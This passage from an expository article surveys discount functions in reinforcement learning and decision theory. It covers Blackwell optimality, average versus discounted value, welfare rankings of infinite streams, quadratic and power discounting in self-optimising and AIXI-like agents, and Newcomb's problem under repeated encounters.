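The latest improvement comes from comparing fewer policies. If a policy isn't optimal, we can improve it by changing its action in a single state, so Allamigeon and colleagues compare only policies that differ in one state. This gives polynomials of about half the degree, with much smaller coefficients. They also write these polynomials in terms of x = (1−γ)/γ, so they need to show that the roots stay away from 0 instead of 1. A polynomial with integer coefficients of size at most H has no positive root below 1/(2H), because for smaller x its lowest-degree term is larger than all the others combined.

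No bound that covers every environment can be much better. Allamigeon and colleagues show this with a family of environments. In the ten-state version, the agent can wait, for a reward of 0, or attempt a climb, for a reward of −1. The climb has nine stages, each of which succeeds with probability 1/2, and any failure sends the agent back to the start. At the top it receives a reward of 1 per step forever. An attempt succeeds 1 time in 512, so it is worthwhile only if γ is above about 0.998. In general, the discount rate at which this agent starts to climb is at most about 1/((2W−1)·M^(n−1)). The bound contains the same term M^(n−1), but it is not known whether the factor B is necessary.

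The bound has to depend on the probabilities, because making each stage of the climb less likely to succeed moves the threshold closer to 1 without adding any states.

If every action has only one possible result, the threshold need not be so close to 1. With rewards of a fixed maximum size, 1/(1−γ) at the threshold grows no faster than e^(c·√n·ln n) for some constant c. In the worst known examples, it grows like e^(c′·(n·ln n)^(1/3)) for another constant c′, so a gap remains between the bound and the examples. Some of Gaubert and colleagues' bounds, though not the one in the table, relied on a number theory theorem whose published statement omitted a condition. The 2026 paper corrects those bounds.

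### Where no discount factor is high enough

Blackwell's theorem fails for the row of exits because the row is infinite. The agent's preference between two neighbouring exits switches only once, at γ = 1 − 1/(t+2)², but these switching points (0.75, 0.889, 0.9375 and so on) approach 1 with no last one. If the row stopped after a hundred exits, the last switch would be at 0.9999, and above that the agent would always walk to the end.

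An agent that has to learn can have the same problem even in a very simple environment, because what it should do depends on which of infinitely many possible beliefs it holds. Take the earlier choice between a safe arm that gives a reward of 0.55 and an arm with an unknown success rate, where more patient agents tolerated more failures before switching to the safe arm. After any number of failures, there is still some chance that the unknown arm succeeds more than 55% of the time, and a sufficiently patient agent will give up the safe reward to find out.

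The limiting policy therefore never stops pulling the uncertain arm. If that arm succeeds only 20% of the time, the policy earns 0.2 per step forever instead of 0.55. But for every γ below 1, the Bayes-optimal agent eventually switches arms, and its regret goes to zero as γ goes to 1. This is why learning theorists use a separate policy for each γ and take the limit of the policies' regrets, not of the policies themselves.

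*On the existence of optimal stationary policies for average Markov decision processes* (2020) notes that when there are infinitely many states, the average-reward criterion may have no optimal policy that fixes one action for each state. It surveys conditions that guarantee such a policy exists.

Even with finitely many states, a Blackwell optimal policy may not exist. *Beyond discounted returns* (2023) studies agents that do not know the transition probabilities exactly and plan for the worst case within a set of possible probabilities. If the worst case can shift continuously as γ changes, the values of two actions can cross infinitely often as γ approaches 1. The paper gives an example where this happens and no policy is Blackwell optimal. Grand-Clément and Petrik show that a Blackwell optimal policy still exists if the set has finitely many corners, as a polygon does, and the worst-case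 probabilities for each state and action can vary independently.

### When average and discounted value agree

Instead of changing γ, we can keep the discount function fixed and consider what happens as the agent's age increases. Hutter proves that the long-run average reward from the first step onwards equals the limit, as k goes to infinity, of the normalised discounted value of the rewards still to come at step k, provided both limits exist. This holds for any sequence of rewards between 0 and 1 and any age-dependent discount function whose weights have a finite sum and never increase.

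The average reward can converge even when the discounted value does not. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 once, then 0 twice, then 1 three times, then 0 four times, and so on. Its average reward approaches 1/2. But at γ = 0.95, the discounted value is more than 0.99 at the start of a run of 101 ones and less than 0.01 at the start of the 102 zeros that follow. Because the runs keep getting longer while the horizon stays the same, the discounted value swings between nearly 1 and nearly 0 forever.

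The agent's horizon would have to grow with its age to cover many runs at once. Hutter proves that if the horizon grows at least in proportion to age, the discounted limit exists whenever the average does. If it grows at most in proportion to age, the average exists whenever the discounted limit does. Exponential discounting meets only the second condition.

If we instead measure the same rewards from the first step and let γ go to 1, the discounted value approaches 1/2. *A uniform Tauberian theorem in optimal control* (2010) quotes a general result from William Feller's 1971 textbook. The range over which the discounted value keeps swinging as γ goes to 1 always lies within the range over which the average keeps swinging as the number of steps grows. So if the average converges, the discounted value converges to the same number.

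Comparing an agent's *best* average over m steps with its best discounted value takes more care, because the agent may use a different policy for every m and every γ. Ehud Lehrer and Sylvain Sorin proved in 1992 that if either value converges uniformly, meaning at a guaranteed speed from all starting states, the other does too, and to the same limit. They also gave an example without uniform convergence in which the two limits differ. Even when the limits agree, there may be no policy that achieves them. In the version of the exits with a steady reward, both limits are 1, but no policy earns an average of 1.

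### Endless streams of welfare

Economists and philosophers who give future generations the same weight as the present one also have to compare infinite totals. They usually describe a future as an endless list of numbers, one for each generation's welfare. They want a ranking of these lists that is impartial, so that swapping two generations' welfare makes no difference, and sensitive, so that making one generation better off and none worse off is always an improvement.

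A discounted sum is sensitive to each generation's utility but not impartial between generations. *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions* (2025) studies ranking these streams by their long-run average, which is impartial but doesn't change when a single generation is helped.

Peter Diamond showed in 1965 that no complete ranking can be impartial, sensitive and continuous. Continuity means roughly that tiny changes to everyone's welfare cannot reverse a clear preference. In 2003 Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved that even if continuity is dropped, no rule that gives each list a numerical score can be both impartial and sensitive.

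Their argument uses only lists of zeros and ones. Pair each generation with a different fraction between 0 and 1, using every fraction. For any real number r between 0 and 1, let A(r) be the list that gives a 1 to every generation whose fraction is below r, and let B(r) be the same list with one more generation raised from 0 to 1. By sensitivity, B(r) scores higher than A(r). If s is greater than r, then A(s) has infinitely many ones that A(r) lacks. Impartiality lets us move the extra 1 in B(r) to one of those places without changing its score, so A(s) scores higher than B(r). Each r therefore has a gap between the scores of A(r) and B(r), and no two gaps overlap. But each gap contains a fraction, and there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than fractions, so no score can be both sensitive and impartial.

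A complete ranking can be impartial and sensitive if it need not come from a score. But Luc Lauwers showed that such a ranking implies the existence of a kind of set that mathematicians can't construct explicitly, so nobody can write the ranking down. If impartiality must also hold under infinitely many swaps, even an incomplete ranking can't be both impartial and sensitive. For example, changing a 0 to a 1 in a list with infinitely many of each should improve it, yet we can rearrange the new list to match the old one. *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (2024) examines rankings that keep this stronger form of impartiality.

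Another response is to accept that some lists are not comparable. Under the overtaking criterion, one list is better than another if its running total is higher from some point on. A list of all ones overtakes a list that starts with a 0 and continues with ones, because its total stays ahead by 1. This criterion is sensitive, and it is impartial for any finite number of swaps. But it cannot rank 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, … against 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, …, because neither running total stays ahead of the other.

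Averaging the lead over time makes this case a tie. *An axiomatic approach to Markov decision processes* (2017) derives this version, average overtaking, from axioms about welfare and shows that an optimal policy exists within the class of policies it considers. Discounting both lists and letting γ go to 1 also gives a tie, because the difference between their discounted sums, (1−γ)/(1+γ²), goes to 0. Under Blackwell's criterion, the list that starts with 1 is still better, because that difference is positive at every γ below 1.

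*Limit of the Solutions for the Finite Horizon Problems* (2008) and *Treating the Future Equally* give conditions under which the limit of the best finite-horizon plans is also the best infinite-horizon plan under the overtaking criterion. The exit problem can't satisfy these conditions, because the limit of its finite-horizon plans is never to leave, and leaving at any exit overtakes that. The criterion correctly ranks walking forever last, but no exit is best because the next one always overtakes it.

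A different difficulty, raised by the philosopher Toby Ord, is that such methods assume we should compare two futures one moment at a time. Two endless futures could contain the same people with the same welfare, but with two people born each year in the first and one in the second. The first would overtake the second, although nobody is better off in it.

Ord also describes a choice that avoids the problem of infinite totals. Developing a risky technology would either cause human extinction or multiply welfare at every later time by k. If the chance of survival is p, the expected total is p·k times the total without the technology, so the risk is worthwhile when p·k is above 1. This holds over any finite period, with or without discounting.

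## Discount functions whose horizon grows with age

An agent can become more patient as it ages without ever abandoning a plan, because any fixed list of weights with a finite sum is time-consistent. Power discounting uses one such list, under which the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age.

### A horizon equal to the agent's age

The simplest example gives step k the weight 1/(k(k+1)), so the first four weights are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and 1/20. Hutter calls this quadratic discounting, because the weights are close to 1/k². Each weight is the difference between two fractions:

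1/(k(k+1)) = 1/k − 1/(k+1).

When we add up the weights from step k onwards, every fraction except the first cancels:

(1/k − 1/(k+1)) + (1/(k+1) − 1/(k+2)) + … = 1/k.

The remaining weight at age k is therefore 1/k. After h more steps it falls to 1/(k+h), which is half of 1/k when h = k. So the effective horizon equals the agent's age, which is 10 steps at step 10 and 1,000 steps at step 1,000. Hutter suggests that people are similar, since someone aged k years rarely plans more than about k years ahead.

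The weight is multiplied by k/(k+2) from step k to step k+1. This factor is 1/3 at step 1, 0.95 at step 38 and 0.99 at step 198, so as the agent ages, it discounts each next step like an increasingly patient exponential discounter.

Other lists of weights make the horizon grow faster or more slowly.

| Weight on step k | Remaining weight at age k | Effective horizon at age 100 | Effective horizon at age 10,000 |
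|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95^k | 20·0.95^k | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| e^(−√k)/√k | about 2e^(−√k) | about 14 | about 139 |
| 1/(k(k+1)) | 1/k | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1/(k·ln²k) | about 1/ln k | about 9,900 | about 100 million |

The second function comes from Leike, whose formula for its horizon omits a factor of 2 in the main term. For power weights k^(−β), the horizon is about 2^(1/(β−1)) − 1 times the agent's age, which is 3 times at β = 1.5 and 0.41 times at β = 3.

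### Long investments become worthwhile

An exponential discounter with γ = 0.95 never accepts 14 steps without reward in return for 1 per step afterwards, if it could have a steady 0.5 instead. A quadratic discounter accepts once it is old enough. At age k, the rewards that follow d unrewarded steps hold a share of the remaining weight equal to

(1/(k+d)) / (1/k) = k/(k+d).

This is more than 1/2 whenever d is less than k. The agent therefore accepts the 14-step investment from step 15 onwards, and it accepts an investment of any length d once it is old enough. If the investment succeeds only with probability p, and the agent otherwise returns to 0.5, the condition becomes d < p·k. At age 1,000 the agent will wait up to 99 steps for a 10% chance of success, whereas the exponential discounter would wait at most one step.

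If the offer stays open, the agent waits beyond the first step at which accepting beats refusing forever, because the unrewarded steps carry less weight later. Under the agent's original weights, starting at step k gains 1/(k+d) − 1/(2k), which is largest when k is about 2.4 times d. With d = 14, the best starting date is step 34. The agent plans this at step 1 and carries it out. It does not postpone forever, because the gain approaches zero as k grows.

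The same reasoning applies to a single trial of an unfamiliar option. The agent with γ = 0.9 never tried the option with a 1 in 20 chance of always paying 1, against a safe 0.5. The quadratic discounter prefers trying it now to trying it one step later when the odds in the option's favour, 1/19, exceed the agent's one-step discount rate at step k, 2/(k+2). The two are equal at step 36, so the agent tries the option at step 36 or 37. Since 2/(k+2) goes to zero, an agent that lives long enough will try such an option however small its chance of success, provided the chance is positive.

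Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, looked for this growing patience in a simulation. Their agent knew its environment, so the simulation tested planning, not learning. At each step, the agent could take a reward of 4 or move towards a reward of 1,000 that took six consecutive moves to reach. Over 200 steps, always taking the small reward earned 792, and always pursuing the large one earned 33,000. An exponential discounter took the small rewards when γ was 0.4 or less, pursued the large ones when γ was 0.6 or more, and switched erratically between them at 0.5. With power weights k^(−1.01), the agent took small rewards for about 100 steps, then began to mix in large ones, and finally pursued only those, earning 15,412 in total.

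The discount weights cannot explain this delay, though it looks like the effect of a horizon that grows with age. At step 1, the large reward is six steps into the agent's life, so its weight is 6^(−1.01), or about 0.16, and it is worth about 164. Six small rewards together are worth less than 10. An exact planner would therefore have gone for the large reward from the start. The delay probably comes from the agent's planner, which estimates values by random search and needed different settings for power discounting.

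In both the exponential and hyperbolic results, the agent's choices differ from those its discount function implies. At γ = 0.4 the large reward is worth 10.2 and the six small ones 6.6, yet the agent took the small ones. With hyperbolic weights, it became far-sighted only when κ rose above 1.8, although a higher κ means steeper discounting. At exactly 1.8 it planned at every step to take one more small reward and then start working towards the large one, but it never started. This resembles procrastination, but an exact hyperbolic planner would have started at once for every κ that Lamont and colleagues tried.

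### The starting date

A quadratic discounter's choices depend on its age. It refuses a 14-step investment at step 10 but accepts an identical one at step 20, if each is a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. The agent would have approved both decisions at step 1, so it has not changed its mind. However, two copies of the same program, started on different days, can disagree about the same choice. If both face the row of exits, and each exit now gives its reward at every later step, a copy that arrives at step 1 leaves by the first exit, while one that arrives at step 101 walks on to the tenth.

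When the discount function depends on the agent's age, someone has to decide when to start counting. If an operator restarts the program and resets the age to 1, the agent's horizon shrinks, and it may abandon an investment it was halfway through. An exponential discounter would carry on as before because its horizon doesn't depend on its age.

The first step also gets half of the total weight, and the first 99 steps together get 99%. By the first-step bound, the agent's average regret over a pair of environments therefore cannot be guaranteed to be below 1/4.

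A designer can reduce this problem by starting the clock at a higher number. If it starts at 1,000, the first step gets only 1/1,001 of the weight and the agent looks 1,000 steps ahead from the outset. But this requires the designer to choose a time scale in advance, and Hutter liked power discounting partly because it avoids that choice.

### Episodes of unknown length

In some tasks the starting date is a real event, such as a visitor's arrival at a website. Suppose the chance that a visitor stays for at least h steps is 1/h². A visitor who has stayed for 100 steps has an even chance of staying for at least about 41 more, and one who has stayed for 1,000 steps has an even chance of staying for at least about 414 more. A program that serves the visitor should look further ahead as the visit gets longer, and return to a short horizon for the next visitor.

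*Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths* proves regret bounds for tasks like this, using the equivalence between survival probabilities and discount weights. Over T episodes, the algorithm estimates how actions lead from one state to another. It ignores steps so late that their total weight is very small, then computes values backwards from the last remaining step. At each step it multiplies the value of the next state by the ratio of the next weight to the current one and adds a bonus for actions it has rarely tried.

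With S states and A actions, and leaving out logarithmic terms, the total regret for exponential weights is at most about

√(S·A·T) / (1−γ)^1.5.

For power weights h^(−p) with p of at least 2, it is at most about

√(S·A) · T^(p/(2p−1)).

The exponent is 2/3 at p = 2 and approaches 1/2 as p rises. Playing 10,000 times as many episodes divides the bound on average regret by 100 with exponential weights, but by only about 22 with p = 2. The slower weights also require the algorithm's planning depth to grow faster with T, like T^(1/3) at p = 2, compared with ln T for exponential weights.

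When p lies between 1 and 2, the bound has an extra factor of (p−1)^(−p/(p−1)). This factor is 8 at p = 1.5 but 100 billion at p = 1.1, so the bound gives almost no useful guarantee for very heavy-tailed episodes.

The algorithm can also estimate the distribution of lengths from completed episodes. This leaves the exponential bound unchanged and raises the exponent for power weights to (p+1)/(2p), or 3/4 at p = 2, once there are enough episodes. The paper's introduction gives a different exponent, p/(1+2p), which would mean the algorithm learns faster when it doesn't know the distribution.

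On a small simulated taxi task with 100 episodes, the algorithm had lower regret when γ was 0.95 or 0.975 than versions that assumed a fixed length. With power weights, it only matched the best fixed-length version.

### When a growing horizon lets a Bayes-optimal agent learn

For an agent that lives only once, the main argument for a growing horizon is a theorem about self-optimising policies that Hutter proved in 2002. A policy is self-optimising in a class of environments if, in every environment in the class, the gap between the best value still available and the policy's own value goes to zero after *any* history. The policy must therefore eventually do well even when it takes over from an agent that behaved badly or never explored. Lattimore and Hutter note that self-optimisation is stronger than asymptotic optimality, which considers only the histories that the policy itself produces.

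The theorem is that if some policy is self-optimising in a class, the Bayes-optimal policy is too, as long as its prior gives every environment in the class nonzero weight. As with learnable classes, the Bayes-optimal policy's average gap, weighted by the agent's current beliefs, is no larger than the self-optimising policy's, which goes to zero. Since the agent's belief in the true environment stays away from zero, the Bayes-optimal policy's gap in that environment must go to zero.

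A growing horizon matters because it allows a self-optimising policy to exist. In a bandit, 100 pulls might be enough to judge an untried arm with reasonable confidence. At γ = 0.95, the next 100 steps hold 99.4% of the remaining weight at every age, so testing the arm always uses up nearly everything the agent cares about. For a quadratic discounter at age k, those steps hold a share of 100/(k+100), which is half at age 100 and 1% at age 9,900, and approaches zero as k grows.

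According to Hutter, quadratic discounting gives self-optimising policies in bandits and in ergodic Markov decision processes, where the agent keeps returning to every state whatever it does. The result also covers environments in which the next observation depends on a fixed number of past steps, and some more general ones. It does not cover environments with traps, and Hutter remarks that the real world is not ergodic, since someone who loses an arm cannot get it back.

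### When a long horizon makes learning impossible

The class of all computable environments is too broad for Hutter's theorem, because no policy is self-optimising in it. A growing horizon can make things worse in this class. Lattimore and Hutter study its deterministic environments. They call an agent strongly asymptotically optimal if its gap goes to zero, and weakly asymptotically optimal if the gap's average over all steps so far goes to zero. A weakly optimal agent can keep making serious mistakes, provided they take up a shrinking fraction of its time.

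With quadratic weights, no policy, computable or not, is even weakly asymptotically optimal. The proof starts with an environment that has two actions. "Up" always gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" always gives 1/4, so the best policy always plays up.

Suppose the agent plays down at every step from t to 2t. These steps carry half of the discount weight remaining at step t, so the agent's value there is about 1/8 below the best. The gap stays above 1/16 until step 1.5t. The steps from t to 1.5t are a quarter of the first 2t steps, so the average gap over those 2t steps is at least 1/64. A weakly optimal agent can do this only finitely many times, so there is some step T after which it never again plays down all the way from t to 2t.

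Lattimore and Hutter then change the environment so that such a run, if it begins after T, unlocks a reward of 1 for playing down at every later step. The agent never completes such a run, so it observes no difference and earns at most 1/2 per step. A run starting at step t would earn 1/4 per step for half of the remaining weight and 1 per step for the other half, a weighted average of 5/8. The agent therefore falls short by at least 1/8 at every late step, so it is not weakly optimal.

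The quadratic discounter fails because a test as long as its horizon is also as long as its life so far. If it keeps running such tests, they take up a fixed fraction of its time, and if it stops, it may miss something valuable.

With exponential weights, an agent needs to find only opportunities that pay off within a fixed number of steps. At γ = 0.95, a run of down moves is worth making only if it takes 21 steps or fewer, because 0.95^d must be above 1/3. Once t is larger than that, the best policy also ignores the hidden reward, so missing it leaves no gap between the agent and the best policy. The bounded horizon helps by lowering the benchmark, so the agent can meet the standard even if it collects far less reward than a patient agent could have found.

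Short opportunities can still appear at any age, so the exponential discounter has to keep exploring. Lattimore and Hutter designed an AIXI-like agent for this case. It works through a list of all deterministic computable environments and acts on the first one that fits everything it has seen. At step n, it also starts a burst of random actions with probability 1/n, and the burst lasts ln n steps. In the first million steps, it explores for only about 100.

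This is enough because the true environment is on the list, so the agent changes its model only finitely many times. Suppose the agent's choices under its final model kept falling short of the best policy by some fixed amount. Whenever they did, following the best policy for the true environment would contradict the model within some fixed number of steps, h. Infinitely many bursts begin at such times, and all the late ones last longer than h. With two actions, each of these late bursts has the same positive chance, 1/2^(h+1), of copying the best policy for long enough. Eventually one does and refutes the model, which contradicts the assumption that it was final.

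The guarantee does not cover any realistic lifetime. At γ = 0.95, 99% of the weight lies within 90 steps, and the bursts reach that length only at around step 10^39. The agent is uncomputable because no program can find the first environment on the list that fits. Any computable deterministic policy fails in an environment that computes the policy's next action and rewards only the other action.

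Lattimore and Hutter expect their positive result to extend to horizons that grow no faster than the logarithm of age, and their negative result to horizons that grow at least in proportion to age. They leave open the case of horizons that grow at rates between these two.

### Thompson sampling

Random exploration can meet a different standard of optimality, however fast the horizon grows. In Thompson sampling, an agent draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* studies a version that keeps each draw for one effective horizon, the steps that hold all but a small and shrinking share of the discount weight. It proves that the expected gap from the best available value goes to zero in every environment of any countable class,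 including environments that involve chance.

It therefore applies to quadratic weights, but it doesn't contradict Lattimore and Hutter, because a small expected gap at each late step doesn't imply a small average gap over the agent's actual life. Suppose that, for each n, an agent in the up-and-down environment plays down from step 2^n to step 2^(n+1) with probability 1/n, and otherwise plays up. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite, so the agent is certain to make infinitely many of these runs, and each one raises its average gap back to at least 1/64. But the probability that a given step belongs to a run goes to zero as the step number grows, so the expected gap goes to zero too.

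The horizon does matter for the earlier result that such an agent's undiscounted regret grows more slowly than the number of steps if the agent can recover from its mistakes. Let H_k(ε) be the number of steps ahead that hold all but a fraction ε of the weight at age k. The result requires H_k(ε)/k to go to zero as k grows, for every ε. Quadratic weights don't meet this condition, because their ratio stays at about 1/ε − 1. An agent whose horizon grows in proportion to its age can keep exploring for a fixed fraction of that horizon, and each time this adds a fixed fraction to its total regret.

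Recovery here means that k steps of the worst behaviour have less and less effect on the best value still available as k grows. Exponential weights satisfy the condition on the horizon but make this requirement very strict. If the agent can always undo a mistake by walking back 10 unrewarded steps, the walk takes up 40% of the remaining weight at γ = 0.95, however old the agent is. Recovery would have to get faster over time to meet the requirement.

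The intermediate weights e^(−√k)/√k avoid both problems. Their horizon grows roughly like the square root of age, so it becomes a negligible fraction of the agent's life. The 10-step walk takes up about 5% of the remaining weight at age 10,000 and 0.5% at age 1,000,000. For this theorem, then, the best horizon grows without limit but more slowly than the agent's age.

Thompson sampling can lose much more reward than a Bayes-optimal agent while it learns. Suppose one arm of a bandit gives a reward of 0.99, and one of 100 others gives 1 while the rest give nothing. A Bayes-optimal agent with γ = 0.95 keeps pulling the 0.99 arm and loses 1 unit of reward over 100 steps, relative to the best arm. Thompson sampling tries about half of the other arms before it finds the best one, and loses about 50.

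### Strong optimality with a bounded horizon

Thompson sampling is not strongly asymptotically optimal, because in some environments it makes a mistake of the same size infinitely often. Lattimore and Hutter had already shown that no deterministic policy can be strongly asymptotically optimal for any computable discount function. For example, suppose that γ = 0.95 and that playing down for six unrewarded steps in a row unlocks a reward of 1. An agent that has stopped making six-step tests will never find the reward, but if it keeps making them at predictable times, its gap from the optimal value never shrinks to zero.

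This argument need not apply to a policy that explores at random. In 2019 Cohen, Catt and Hutter described an agent that is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including stochastic ones, provided its horizon is bounded. The agent is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more from doing so.

In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) prove a similar result for an agent called AIQI, which never models its environment. AIQI predicts the discounted reward that will follow each action if it keeps behaving as it does, and takes the action with the highest prediction, except that with a small probability it acts at random. For any ε above 0, AIQI can be set up so that, with probability 1, its gap eventually stays below ε or very close to it. The gap need not go to zero, because the random actions never stop. The proof uses exponential discounting and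 assumes that one of the agent's possible predictors is correct for its own behaviour.

AIXI is self-optimising wherever some policy is, because it can take over from another agent. AIQI lacks this ability. For example, a task might give a reward of 1 for choosing a particular action several times in a row, and 0.2 for starting with any other action. If an earlier agent usually broke off the sequence halfway, AIQI learns from the record that starting the sequence tends to bring little reward, so it avoids the sequence even though it could complete it.

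The bounded horizon is built into AIQI's learning method. The agent can check a prediction only after the rewards it covers have arrived, so it has to wait nearly a full horizon. Under the settings in Kim and Lee's theorem, a gap of 0.1 at γ = 0.95 requires predictions that cover 149 steps and random actions about once every 2,000 steps. At γ = 0.99, the predictions must cover 917 steps.

Kim and Lee state that their results extend to discount functions that fall faster than exponential ones, but power discount functions fall more slowly. A quadratic discounter's prediction at age k would have to cover about 1,999k steps to leave out the same small share of weight as an exponential discounter's prediction at γ = 0.95. The agent therefore could not check a prediction made at step 1,000 until about step 2,000,000.

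## Repeated encounters, and whether steep discounting is a mistake

In Newcomb's problem, an agent faces two boxes. The small one holds 1,000 dollars, and the large one is closed and holds either 1,000,000 dollars or nothing. The agent can take both boxes (two-boxing) or only the large one (one-boxing). A predictor that is almost always right has already put the million in the large box if it predicted one-boxing, and left the box empty otherwise. Since the contents are fixed, two-boxing always brings 1,000 dollars more than one-boxing would. But one-boxers nearly always get 1,000,000 dollars, while two-boxers nearly always get only 1,000. Philosophers have disagreed about the right choice since Robert Nozick published the problem in 1969.

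### Meeting the predictor again

If the agent keeps meeting the predictor, the right choice can depend on its patience. Suppose they meet every n steps, and the predictor fills the large box only if the agent left the small one last time. The agent gets whatever is in the large box today either way. One-boxing therefore costs 1,000 dollars now and brings 1,000,000 at the next meeting, so it pays only if

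1,000,000·γ^n > 1,000, or γ^n > 0.001.

The interval n can be at most 65 steps at γ = 0.9 and 687 at γ = 0.99. The weight on a reward halves with each effective horizon of delay (about 6.6 steps at γ = 0.9 and 69 at γ = 0.99). Ten halvings leave about a thousandth of the weight, so the limit on n is about ten effective horizons for any γ.

This assumes that the agent knows the predictor's rule. An agent that has always two-boxed has only ever found the large box empty, so it has to leave the small box once to learn anything. Suppose it gives the rule a 1% chance of being true and otherwise expects the large box to stay empty whatever it does. If the rule is true, a trial begins a series of gains, one at each meeting. If it is false, the agent loses 1,000 dollars once. The trial is worthwhile if

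0.01·(1,000,000·γ^n − 1,000)/(1−γ^n) > 0.99·1,000,

which requires γ^n to be above about 0.091. At γ = 0.9 the agent experiments only if the meetings are at most 22 steps apart. If they are between 23 and 65 steps apart, it would one-box if it knew the rule, but it never finds out.

Game theorists find a similar threshold in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose to cooperate or defect in every round. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Discounted Repeated Games*, give each player 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Suppose the other player uses a strategy called grim trigger, which cooperates until someone defects and then defects forever. Cooperating has a normalised value of 3. Defecting brings 5 once and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5·(1−γ) + γ. Cooperation is therefore at least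 as good if γ is 1/2 or more. In general the threshold is

(reward for defecting alone − reward for mutual cooperation) / (reward for defecting alone − reward for mutual defection).

The same formula gives the threshold for the boxes. Two-boxing pays 1,001,000 dollars when the large box is full and 1,000 when it is empty, while one-boxing pays 1,000,000 when it is full, so the threshold is 1,000/1,000,000, or 0.001. With n steps between rounds, γ^n replaces γ in both problems.

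| γ | Longest interval for one-boxing, rule known | Longest interval for a trial, rule 1% likely | Longest interval for cooperating with grim trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 65 | 22 | 6 |
| 0.99 | 687 | 238 | 68 |
| 0.999 | 6,904 | 2,395 | 692 |

In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, the philosopher David Lewis describes the one-round dilemma as two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each prisoner. *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners’ Dilemmas* (2022) uses this connection to argue that an agent should one-box if the problem repeats indefinitely and two-box if it occurs only once. The thresholds add a condition to the advice to one-box, since an agent that is too impatient for the interval should two-box however often the problem repeats. Patience is also not always enough to make cooperation the best choice in the dilemma, because defecting is the best reply at every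 γ to a player who always defects.

### The exchange between Demski and Kosoy

In August 2019, Vanessa Kosoy and Abram Demski, who had earlier suggested anchoring a hyperbolic discount curve to one date, discussed long intervals between an agent's meetings with a predictor. Their exchange is in the comments on Finnveden's LessWrong post *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019). Kosoy began by objecting that decision theorists usually take the agent's model of the world as given, whereas a real agent has to learn that the predictor is reliable, which normally takes repeated meetings. Over repeated meetings, any reinforcement learning algorithm will learn to one-box, because one-boxing earns more money.

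Demski then supposed that the meetings were far enough apart for the agent's discounting to make two-boxing worthwhile. For example, with γ = 0.9 and 100 steps between meetings, a million dollars at the next meeting is worth about 27 dollars now, so the agent takes the 1,000 dollars. Demski pointed out that the agent might still prefer to have been one that predictably one-boxes, and might want to commit to one-boxing next time.

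Kosoy replied that this agent should two-box, because it "prefers sacrificing the future for short term gain". If it could make a commitment visible to the predictor, it would take both boxes now and bind itself to one-box at the next meeting. In the example, this would add about 27 dollars to the 1,000 it takes today.

Demski thought this made steep discounting wrong in the same way as hyperbolic discounting, since the agent's preferences at different times conflict. But if the predictor looks only at the previous choice, an exponential discounter is consistent in the sense used so far. Well before a meeting, it prefers the 1,000 dollars at that meeting to the million 100 steps later. It plans to two-box, and it does. It may regret not one-boxing last time, but only because the 1,000 dollars it would have given up is now in the past. In the same way, anyone who discounts may wish they had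 saved more ten years ago.

The agent wants to commit for a different reason. If the predictor responds to the commitment itself, the agent gives up 1,000 dollars and gains 1,000,000 at the same meeting, so committing is worthwhile at any γ above 0. But once the large box is full, the agent would rather take both boxes. This conflict also arises with exponential weights, and making the agent more patient does not remove it if nothing later depends on the choice. Strotz's theorem does not rule it out, because the theorem concerns rewards that depend on what the agent does, not on what someone predicts it will do.

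Demski also suggested that discounting might not be at fault. A two-boxer can imagine the one-boxing strategy and regret not following it. Demski thought that, with the right definition of regret, a learner would one-box. Suppose both sides have time to think before the first meeting, and the predictor is right with probability q even then. One-boxing earns 1,000,000·q dollars on average, and two-boxing earns 1,000 + 1,000,000·(1−q). One-boxing earns more whenever q is above 0.5005, and γ makes no difference because all this money arrives at the first meeting. Demski concluded that a steep discounter does not "really" prefer to two-box.

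Kosoy replied that if the predictor learns only from past choices, two-boxing gives a steep discounter more utility than any strategy that sometimes one-boxes, because the first meeting counts for so much. If the predictor is instead supposed to be right from the start, Kosoy argued, the agent has to learn this, perhaps by meeting many predictors one after another. It would then learn that one-boxing gets the large box filled. Kosoy also doubted that a predictor with much less computing power than the agent could be reliable, since the agent could work out the prediction and do the opposite.

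Demski asked whether Kosoy was treating some discount functions as incorrect and steeper ones as always worse. Kosoy answered that the agents of interest start out ignorant and have to learn, so their discount must be shallow, "otherwise there is no time to learn".

### Deciding early, and the last encounter

Demski accepted that two-boxing makes sense for a steep discounter if the predictor's first guess is fixed. But deciding takes time. If a fast agent calculates until the last moment before choosing, a slower predictor cannot predict the choice. If the agent decides early and sticks to its decision, the predictor may be able to follow its reasoning. Demski suggested that the agent could discover the value of deciding early by spending part of its thinking time on smaller, randomly chosen problems and trying only to do well in each one. Steep discounting gives the agent no reason to avoid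 this practice if it delays no rewards.

Kosoy found this fairly reasonable and sketched a version using the repeated prisoner's dilemma. At the start of each round, the predictor sees the agent's internal state and simulates what it will do. The simulation works as long as the agent doesn't run programs that need too much computation for the predictor to simulate. The agent can then learn that if it avoids such programs and cooperates, the predictor will cooperate too. Kosoy expected the agent to settle on cooperation, provided it could not exploit the predictor.

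In this version the agent benefits in the same round, so the interval between rounds no longer matters. With the amounts from Newcomb's problem and a 1% chance that the predictor responds in this way, trying it costs 990 dollars on average and immediately brings in 9,990 on average, so even an agent that cared only about the present would try. The steep discounter had difficulty in the earlier version because it had to wait 100 steps for the million.

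In Demski's other case, the agent expects no more problems of this kind. It has no future reward to protect, so it tends to two-box. Even a weak predictor can foresee this, so the agent does worse than one that predictably one-boxes.

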